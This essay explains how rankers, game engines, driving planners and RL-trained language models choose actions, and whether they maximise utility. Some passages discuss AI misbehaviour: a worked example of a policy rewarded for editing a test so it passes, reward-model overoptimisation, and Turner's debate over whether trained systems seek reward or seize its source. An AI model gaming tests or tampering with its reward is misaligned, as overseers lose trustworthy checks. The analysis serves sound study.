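Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to boards, uses the word "utility" for its ranking score. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, write the utility of item x for request s as:

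u(s, x; w) = Σ wᵢ hᵢ(s, x)

Here hᵢ is the predicted value of outcome i, such as a save, and wᵢ is its weight. The system computes this score for about 2,000 candidates per request and shows those that score highest. Companies usually apply one set of weights to everybody and revise it through offline analysis and live experiments, which can take months. Pinterest instead chooses weights for each request using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work well.

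An action in this case is a pair of weights, one for saves and one for showing Pins in a related-Pin context. Each weight has seven possible values, which makes 49 pairs, and all the other weights stay fixed. To collect training data, Pinterest served some requests with randomly chosen pairs and recorded two rewards for each: 1 if the user saved at least one Pin, and 1 if they saw at least one related Pin. A neural network then learned to predict both rewards from the weight pair and from information about the user, their recent actions and the context of the request. On a live request, the program takes the pair with the highest value of:

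α × predicted related-Pin reward + (1 − α) × predicted save reward

Suppose one pair has predicted rewards of 0.50 for related Pins and 0.20 for saves, and another has 0.35 and 0.25. With α at 0.3, they score 0.29 and 0.28, so the program uses the first. With α at 0.2, they score 0.26 and 0.27, so it uses the second. Pinterest staff choose α after looking at a chart of the available trade-offs and can change it without retraining anything. In live tests, the method increased "successful sessions", a core measure of engagement at the company, by 0.13%.

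So the program takes a maximum twice, first over weight pairs and then over Pins. The first step adjusts the second step's utility function as a means of getting saves and related-Pin views. Both steps consider only the current request, because Zhou and colleagues set the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, to zero.

Such a score can include more than user reactions. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a product search system at the delivery company DoorDash that adds weighted predictions of clicks, additions to the cart, purchases and relevance. Relevance is graded from 0 to 2, and the system uses its expected value. An item with a 90% chance of being at least moderately relevant and a 50% chance of being highly relevant has an expected relevance of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The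 team set the weights through offline tests and live experiments.

In one of their comparisons, adding relevance to the ranking formula improved the ranking much more than training the network to predict relevance did. A model trained only on engagement scored 0.812 on a standard measure of how well a ranking puts relevant items first, where 1 is perfect. Training the network to predict relevance as well, but leaving relevance out of the formula, raised the score to 0.823. Including relevance in the formula raised it to 0.962.

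### Acting above a threshold

Many classifiers choose between just two actions. A bank's fraud detector blocks a payment or lets it through, and a triage program sends a patient for urgent examination or leaves them in the queue. Let p be the probability of fraud, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the payment then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm, and allowing it has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

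p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19, the threshold for blocking a payment is a fraud probability of 1/20, or 0.05. A payment with an 8% chance of being fraudulent has an expected cost of 0.92 if the bank blocks it and 1.52 if the bank allows it. The detector should therefore block it, even though it is probably legitimate. The same calculation works for triage, where a false alarm is a needless examination and a miss is an undetected illness.

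The running program may contain no costs, only an instruction to compare p with 0.05. In that case it is an as-if maximiser, and any calculation from costs took place earlier. The bank might have picked 0.05 because its investigators can handle only a limited number of alerts a day. The program's choices would still fit costs of 1 and 19, or 10 and 190. If the cost of a miss doubles from 19 to 38, a program that calculates its threshold from the costs will lower it to about 0.026, whereas a fixed threshold stays at 0.05 until someone edits it.

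X's spam rules involve a similar trade-off. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, describes a spam classifier that catches as much spam as possible and so produces more false alarms. X uses it to keep posts out of strangers' feeds, but applies looser rules to people who follow the author, because a false alarm would hide something they had asked to see. The formula gives the same pattern. If the penalty is 1 for wrongly hiding a post from a stranger, 6 for wrongly hiding it from a follower, and still 19 for a miss, the thresholds are 0.05 for strangers and 0.24 for followers. A post with a 10% chance of being spam would be hidden from strangers but stay visible to followers. X's visibility rules check labels and do not need to calculate these penalties or thresholds.

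### How much of the feed the score decides

Rankers come about as close to literal maximisation as any systems in use today, but the weighted sum affects the result less than one would expect from the formula.

Utility maximisation describes only the choice among the candidates that retrieval supplies. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. Retrieval finds posts from unfollowed accounts by similarity to the viewer, so the post that would have scored highest may never get a score. Filters narrow the list further. Neither step conflicts with maximising, because a maximiser can only choose from the options it has.

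The diversity rules are harder to reconcile with a fixed utility for each post. X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, down to a minimum of 0.25. Suppose the same person wrote posts A and B from the earlier example, and somebody else wrote post C, which scores 0.10. B's score falls from 0.14 to 0.0875, so C ranks above it. Without A among the candidates, B would keep its 0.14 and rank above C. The order of B and C therefore depends on whether A is a candidate, so no fixed set of utilities for the three posts can produce both rankings.

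X's program scores posts separately and then corrects the scores using the diversity rule. It does not compare whole feeds when it applies this rule, although a utility function over whole feeds could account for this adjustment by giving extra value to variety. X designed the prediction network so that a post's score would not depend on the other posts in the batch, but the diversity rule reintroduces that dependence later.

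Other rules move posts for reasons not included in the summed score. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. This exploration gives new posts a chance to find an audience but somewhat lowers the current feed's predicted engagement. Another step balances score against variety among the top posts, and the advertising code may reorder posts again so that adverts appear only beside suitable ones. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* also describes prompts and account suggestions that the program inserts after ranking, and an item that it can pin to the top.

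Even if X always showed the highest-scoring post, the score would cover only one step. The formula contains predicted reactions to a single post and has no term for whether the viewer will be glad they opened the app or will open it next month, though the choice of post affects both. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* notes that an earlier version multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but that their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. Scores affect reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, which the formula does not model.

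### Is the score the system's goal?

There is a fairly good case that a ranker has a goal in the thin sense that Shah and Fernandez use. It explicitly represents a simple scoring function and picks whatever scores highest. Someone who knows the function can predict much of a feed far more quickly than by tracing every line of code, and can also predict what happens when an engineer changes a weight.

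Something with a goal will usually try another route when the first one fails. If a viewer scrolls past a post, X's ranker does not try another way to get the like. It scores another list when the next request arrives. If an engineer sets the weight of a like to zero, the ranker uses the new sum, and nothing in the program favours the old one.

It is also unclear what the goal would be. In the version of the example with a report weight of −50, B scores 0.24 and A scores 0.175. Suppose the network has estimated the chance of a reply to B at 0.03 when it is really 0.01. B's real expected value is then 0.04, but the program still shows B first. The ranker has made a mistake if its goal is real reactions, but has succeeded completely if its goal is a high predicted score. Engineers would treat this as a mistake and improve the network, but that is evidence about their aims more than the program's.

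The score does not match what users value either. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The "For You" algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. People often engage with things that anger them, and a formula that rewards replies gives such posts higher scores. The score also does not match X's stated goals. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as saying that the company hopes to create a system that people like and trust and that feels fair, but the formula has no term for trust or fairness.

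"Selection rule" therefore seems a better name for the score than "goal". The process around the ranker has something closer to a goal. People change a weight, run a live experiment and keep the change if it improves the figures they care about. If one approach fails, they try others, and they can take account of effects over weeks or months. At Pinterest, a program now sets two of the weights, but people still decide which rewards it predicts and how to balance them.

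## Systems that look ahead before acting

X's feed ranker scores each post without considering what might happen afterwards. A chess program cannot choose moves this way, because a move that wins a queen may allow checkmate two moves later. Backward induction, which works back from the end of the game, would solve the problem in principle, but the full tree of moves is far too large. Game programs therefore build a small part of the tree and estimate the rest.

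### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value for the position. The value is an estimate of the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Before each move, the program runs many simulations. In each simulation, it:

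1. follows moves down the part of the tree it has already built, until it reaches a position it has not examined
2. adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it
3. uses the network's estimate to update the average value of every move on the path.

A formula determines which moves a simulation follows. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the version in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. At each position, the program follows the move with the highest:

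Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the probability the network gave it. N(a) is the number of simulations that have followed the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The multiplier c is 1.25 + log((N + 19,653)/19,652), which stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but few simulations have followed.

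Suppose a position has two moves, A and B, with network probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The program has tried each once and estimated their values at 0.6 and 0.5. With c at 1.25, the next four simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Follows | New estimate | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.85 | A | 0.2 | A: 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.93 | B | 0.7 | B: 0.60 |
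| 5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | B | 0.9 | B: 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | B | 0.7 | B: 0.70 |

In simulation 3, the program looks one step beyond A and finds a strong reply for the opponent, so A's average drops and the search switches to B. After six simulations, B has four visits and A has two, so the program plays B.

In competitive play the program usually makes the most visited move, which may not be the one with the highest average. If the search had stopped after simulation 3, the program would have played A, with two visits and an average of 0.40, over B, with one visit and an average of 0.50. Choosing by visit count is safer because an average based on one or two visits is unreliable. With hundreds of simulations (MuZero used 800 per move in board games), the two measures rarely disagree by much, because the formula keeps sending the search back to moves with high averages.

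During training, MuZero sometimes picks its move at random, with probabilities that depend on the visit counts and a temperature setting. If move B has four visits and the other move has two, B's chance of being picked is 67% at temperature 1 and 94% at 0.25, the lowest temperature used in the Atari video games.

Unlike backward induction, tree search values a position by averaging the results of the moves it tried, including some bad ones. As the search continues, the better moves make up most of the average, which in the long run approaches the value of best play.

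AlphaZero comes close to being a literal maximiser, and its utility function is easy to state. A guaranteed draw is worth 0, the same as an even chance of winning or losing. A human player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would prefer the gamble, but AlphaZero's utility function doesn't include tournament standings. Its predecessor for Go, AlphaGo Zero, maximised the probability of winning, since its games could end only in a win or a loss.

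The network's probabilities keep the search small enough to be practical. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, then a champion program with a hand-built scoring formula, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out where each move led. MuZero learned to predict this, so it could also play Atari games without being given their rules. Each position in its search tree is a list of numbers that training shaped only to predict rewards, values and good moves. MuZero therefore ranks predicted futures using numbers that need not describe the board or the screen.

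### Cars and robots that choose the cheapest path

A trajectory planner applies a similar idea to movement. In a car, it generates a set of possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts what nearby road users will do, and gives each path a penalty score. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and a fraction of a second later the planner repeats the process with new sensor data. Planners for robot arms work similarly, with penalties for factors such as energy use and passing too close to an obstacle.

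Suppose a stopped van blocks the lane. The planner charges 1 point per second of delay, 5 points for crossing the centre line and 100,000 points for a collision:

| Path | Delay | Crossing | Expected collision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Pass slowly | 6 | 5 | 0.00002 × 100,000 = 2 | 13 |
| Pass quickly | 2 | 5 | 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 | 17 |

The car passes slowly. If engineers multiply the cost assigned to a collision by ten, the expected costs of the three paths become 20, 31 and 107, and the car waits. Minimising expected cost is the same as maximising expected utility with the signs reversed, so this planner literally maximises expected utility over the paths it generates. Some planners also reject any path whose collision risk exceeds a limit, however much time it would save, and no fixed collision cost reproduces that rule exactly.

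An end-to-end driving network instead turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, or a path. In the simplest version, developers train it on recordings of human drivers, minimising a number that measures how far its output is from what the humans did. The finished network does not have to generate alternatives or score them. It might pass the van slowly because drivers in similar recordings did. It has no collision penalty for engineers to raise, so to make it more cautious they would need to change the training or add another component.

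A system trained to imitate people also may not make choices that fit a sensible utility function. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error would average the two paths and steer into the obstacle. Developers avoid this by having the network produce several possible paths with probabilities. The car may then go left on one occasion and right on the next.

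A system can combine the two designs. A network can propose human-like paths and a cost function can choose among them, or a network can learn the costs. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes similar combinations in robotics, where systems turn a spoken or written instruction into a scoring function and use a learned model to evaluate possible futures.

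Unlike X, which published its ranker, makers of cars and robots seldom publish their planning code, so outsiders often cannot tell how much of a machine's behaviour comes from each design. Even a system labelled "end-to-end" may still use a cost function to check the network's path. In the van example, anyone with access to the software could test for this by changing the penalty for a collision and seeing whether the car's choice changes.

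### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network may have learned to plan even without an explicit search procedure. MuZero still played Atari games well when Schrittwieser and colleagues limited it to a single simulation per move, so that the network alone picked each action. They suggest that the network had gained some of the benefits of search during training.

Researchers looking for planning inside a network may find that its activations (the numbers its layers compute) contain information about future moves, that this information affects the network's action, or that the network compares several options by value, as a literal maximiser does. Evidence for either of the first two does not establish the third.

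The best-studied case is Leela Chess Zero, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as an open-source version of AlphaZero. The full engine uses tree search, but its network can also pick moves without search, in one pass through its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network without search on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight to a black pawn, then checkmates with a rook.

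To test whether the network represents such a follow-up, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. The probe identified the square of White's second move with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network its accuracy was 15%, so the probe was not simply computing the answer itself.

The researchers tested causation by altering the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and recording the resulting activations. They then copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. When they did this for the later move's square in one of the middle layers, the correct first move's odds fell by enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of this effect on the log odds. They also found a component that often passes information from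 the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero could reduce a 50% probability to 18% or lower, but only in slightly more than a tenth of the puzzles.

These results show that in some difficult positions Leela represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to testing this with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the activations for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, so the two lines compete and their later moves affect the result. But the network could do this without computing a value for each line, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz also found traces of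 moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves, although the probe was much less accurate that far ahead.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many cases in which Leela's look-ahead works but it still chooses the wrong move. They converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move first. Using probes and interventions like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found that the network still represented the winning line and that this representation raised the winning move's probability.

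Leela's network has a separate output that estimates the result of the game. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output gave better winning chances to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. Comparing the two moves by these estimates would have ruled out the network's choice in those cases.

The final layers seem to favour safe play. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Safe play is probably sensible in most games, so the network may have learned a generally good habit that fails in unusual positions.

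The full engine behaves differently. With the search used in Leela's training, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of the same puzzles. The network supplies both the value estimates and the tendency to choose the wrong move, and the search compares the estimates. This is fairly strong evidence that Leela's network alone does not literally maximise its own value estimates, even though the full engine comes close to doing so.

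### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

The clearest evidence that options compete inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without being given a model of its rules or a search procedure.

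For each square of the board, probes could read which way the network would later push a box off it. These directions joined into routes from boxes to targets, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes became more accurate if the network had to stand still for a few steps before acting.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short path and a long one, and edited the activations so that the network represented the short path as unused. Edits to the last layer made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits in random directions. The plan clearly affects the action, but the evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. It consisted of examples in which the network seemed to start on a blocked route and then replace it.

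In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked directly for a value that the network might assign to each plan. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but did not find such values. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

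A year later, much of the same team traced how the network builds its routes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found groups of activations that each represent movement in one direction. Connections between them extend a route one square at a time, and negative activations at a wall spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes for a box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, one soon won by a slight margin, but both stayed active after the researchers cut the connections between the two directions.

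Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations resemble values, and that the network therefore pursues a learned goal through internal planning. This is reasonable, since the network compares options by a number and approximately takes the highest. But that number is not expected reward, because each step in the game loses 0.1 points, which should make a longer route score lower, and the activations contain no such penalty. The network usually picks short routes because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. The mechanism also has small biases, such as favouring down over right in a tie.

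The network therefore roughly maximises something that usually leads to high reward. It is small, with about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, and plays one game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether networks learn to plan in general.

### Planning in language models

Language models produce text one piece at a time, but they can still prepare for later words. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined how its model Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the concept "rabbit" was already active in the model before it began the second line. Anthropic also reported that when the researchers suppressed this concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they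 inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore shapes the words before it, but the experiment does not show that the model scored "rabbit" against "habit" and chose the better one.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of this sort of planning beyond Claude, in 23 openly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two tests that are easy to confuse. The first checks whether a probe can find the coming rhyme in a model's activations. The second checks whether replacing those activations with ones from a different couplet redirects the ending, and only this test can show that the activations cause the rhyme. Neither test involves comparing the values of possible endings.

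A transformer can in principle carry out a search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. It also proves that training on suitable examples can produce this construction. The construction uses depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. Depth-first search can find a route to a goal without giving any branch a value, so a network that searches need not be maximising utility.

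Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often looks like tree search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined this text in games of four-in-a-row and found that the models looked less far ahead than human players. Once the analysis accounted for how many alternatives a model considered, looking further ahead did not help explain how well it played. Among people, expertise in the game depends mainly on looking further ahead.

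The written plan may describe the wrong position. In an example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained on noughts and crosses was given a board with one O and six empty squares. It described the board as having two Os and one empty square, but still made an optimal move. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) found that models trained on examples of look-ahead learned to imitate its format without reliably learning to predict what would happen.

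## How a trained policy picks an action and what reward has to do with it

A language-model agent acts by writing text. The model is a policy that turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. When the text contains a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs tests, an ordinary program outside the model executes the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

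### From text to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair an application that keeps crashing. To produce one action, the surrounding program:

1. joins the instructions, the request and everything that has happened so far into a single text, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words
2. runs the network, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary (often more than 100,000 of them)
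3. turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, at a temperature the operator has chosen
4. draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the tool call is complete, then executes it.

Suppose the model has begun a tool call, and the only plausible next tokens are "read", "run" and "delete", with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. At temperature 0.5 they are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The agent starts a deletion about once in 28 attempts at the higher temperature and once in 460 at the lower one, whereas a program that always picked the highest-scoring token would never start one.

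The scores set how likely each token is to come next. No step in the loop predicts what will happen to the user's files and rates the result. The network may well represent likely consequences in its activations, as Leela does with future chess moves. A model that writes out its reasoning may also note that deleting a file would break the application. That sentence becomes part of the network's input and lowers the score of "delete". But the program draws tokens from a list of probabilities in the same way whether or not the model has considered the consequences.

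Operators can set the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the likeliest token. This need not produce the likeliest text. Suppose each tool call consists of two tokens, with these probabilities:

| Tool call | First token | Second token | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| read parser | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| read log | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| read settings | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| run tests | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
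| run formatter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Choosing the most likely token at each step gives "read" and then "parser", a call with a probability of 0.24. The most likely call is "run tests", at 0.36, but the program rules it out by choosing "read" first. To find it, the program would have to follow both beginnings and compare the results. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token texts, so a program can follow only a few promising beginnings at once. Even a perfect search would find only the most probable text, which may not be the most useful one.

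A developer can add a step that scores complete answers. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, a separate scorer rates each one, and the program uses the answer with the highest rating. This is literal maximisation over n candidates. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, and a reliable scorer will identify the correct answer. With an unreliable scorer, more attempts also mean more chances to produce a bad answer that the scorer rates highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the general problem that optimising too hard against a learned scorer eventually makes the results worse by the standard the scorer was supposed to represent.

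### What reward does during training

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The simplest way to learn from the scores is the policy gradient:

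change in parameters = η × R × ∇ log P(action | situation)

R is the reward and η is a small number that scales the step. The last term is the direction to move the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to raise the log probability of the sampled action fastest. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1. A reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

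Suppose a policy has two actions, repairing the code and editing the test so that it passes, and one adjustable score for each. Both scores start at 0, so the softmax rule gives each action a 50% chance. The policy edits the test, and the grader, which checks only whether the test passes, gives a reward of 1. With η at 1, the formula raises the score for editing by 0.5 and lowers the score for repairing by 0.5. The chance of editing next time is then 73%. It would be 88% if the reward had been 2. The calculation doesn't compare the two actions' rewards, so the update would be the same even if repairing the code would have earned a reward of 5, because the policy did not try it.

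For a language model, the "action" in this formula is usually a whole response, and its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A positive reward therefore raises the probability of every token in the response, including those that had nothing to do with its success. Developers reduce this effect by having the model attempt each task several times and subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the update uses +0.5 for the first two and −0.5 for the others. The changes then roughly cancel for tokens that are equally common in good and bad attempts, but they still raise the probability of a token that is slightly more common in the good ones.

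*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures than to similar answers that didn't. Training made ChatGPT mention the creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting text to fine-tune new models. The update rule would produce this habit even in a network that had no information about the reward model.

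Training uses reward to update the network's parameters, not as an input to the network. Once training ends, the updates stop, and the deployed network receives no reward. If an engineer deleted the reward model on the day of release, the finished model would behave exactly as before. By contrast, changing a weight in X's ranker reorders the feed at the next request. Companies collect ratings from users and train later versions on them, but a rating arrives too late to affect the answer it rates.

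### Reward minus a penalty

Training on reward alone can push a language model towards strange text that its grader happens to score highly. Many developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The training procedure then looks for the policy π that maximises:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

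Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β is the price of each unit of it. The best policy has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three possible answers, the results look like this:

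| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Fair | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Good | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The product for the good answer at β = 1 is 0.05 × e², or about 0.37. The three products add up to 1.75, so the good answer has a probability of 21%. Halving β raises this to 52%, because it halves the penalty for deviating from the reference model.

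The best policy gives the good answer only a fifth of the time because giving it more often would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always gave it would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.05), about 3, for a total of about −1. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives a reward of 0.35 with no penalty. The mixture in the table has a reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.56. No other policy can do better, because any policy's objective equals β log Z minus β times its divergence from the policy given by the formula. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match.

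No utility function over the three answers would lead an expected-utility maximiser to prefer this mixture to the best single answer. A mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the answers' utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. With the penalty, a mixture can score higher than any single answer, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the answer it gives.

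The formula resembles the softmax rule, with β as the temperature and each answer weighted by its probability under the reference model. But it describes the result of ideal training, and the trained network does not calculate it. A program could approximate it at run time by drawing many answers from the reference model, scoring them all, and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). The program would give each answer nearly as often as an ideally trained network would, but the network would not score its options before choosing.

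Real training falls short of the ideal in any case. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several sources of error: the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may fit its limited data too closely, and the training procedure may not find the best policy.

### Turner's argument

Reward changes the network during training so that whatever computations led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. This is different from ranking outcomes, so reward need not become a utility function inside the trained system. The AI researcher Alex Turner used this distinction in 2022 to dispute the conclusion that a sufficiently capable trained system would seek reward and might seize control of whatever supplies it. Many people had drawn that conclusion because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as a method for producing agents that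 maximise reward.

Turner's example is a robot that puts litter in a bin. A person presses a button to give it reward each time it does this, and training strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising litter and grasping it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would collect less litter in future. If its trained computations steer it towards clean floors, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

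Turner disputes the usual argument that training should produce systems that aim at high reward because it selects for high reward. In Turner's view, training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training favours agents that aim at reward, at the goal or at red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

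Theorems also prove that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon wreck itself, and an agent that doesn't may never find the most rewarding actions. For example, a reward of 5 had no influence on the policy that edited its test until that policy tried repairing the code.

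Turner's point about correlates already had a well-known demonstration in CoinRun, a simple platform game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often ran straight past it. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. A utility function for coins and one for the end of the level fit the agent's behaviour in training equally well, and only moving the coin could distinguish them. An agent that understood the scoring and aimed at reward would have gone for the coin.

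This sort of failure also occurs without reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia, so recognising the hospital helped the classifier predict the disease, but according to Rogero it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### When reward can become the target

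Turner's argument mainly concerned policy-gradient methods, where no search takes place at run time. In AlphaZero, by contrast, reward is close to being the system's target, because its designers wrote a search that favours moves with high estimated results. The same holds for best-of-n selection with a reward model, although this maximises the reward model's rating.

A policy gradient can also train a network that itself pursues reward, as critics of Turner have pointed out. Suppose developers train a network on thousands of short games with two levers. Only one lever gives points, the correct lever occasionally changes, and the network sees the points it gets after each pull. Training will favour a network that uses recent results to work out which lever gives points and pulls that one. The network acquires a model of the levers, which the update rule lacks, and uses it to get points. Strictly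 speaking, it pursues the points on its display, and would presumably keep doing so if someone disconnected the display from the training signal. Still, assuming that it tries to get reward would let us predict its behaviour in a wide range of new games, which the same assumption wouldn't do for the CoinRun agent.

Reinforcement learning could strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward, because the model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning when its own begins. If "what will the grader check?" appears in its written reasoning and the attempt then scores well, the update makes that thought more likely. In 2022 Turner assumed that a network would learn about its tasks long before it had any notion of reward, so early training could not strengthen such thoughts. Turner later acknowledged this possibility and now considers reward-seeking more likely. But Turner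 still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that both reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can have only one, and interferes with the reward process to get it.

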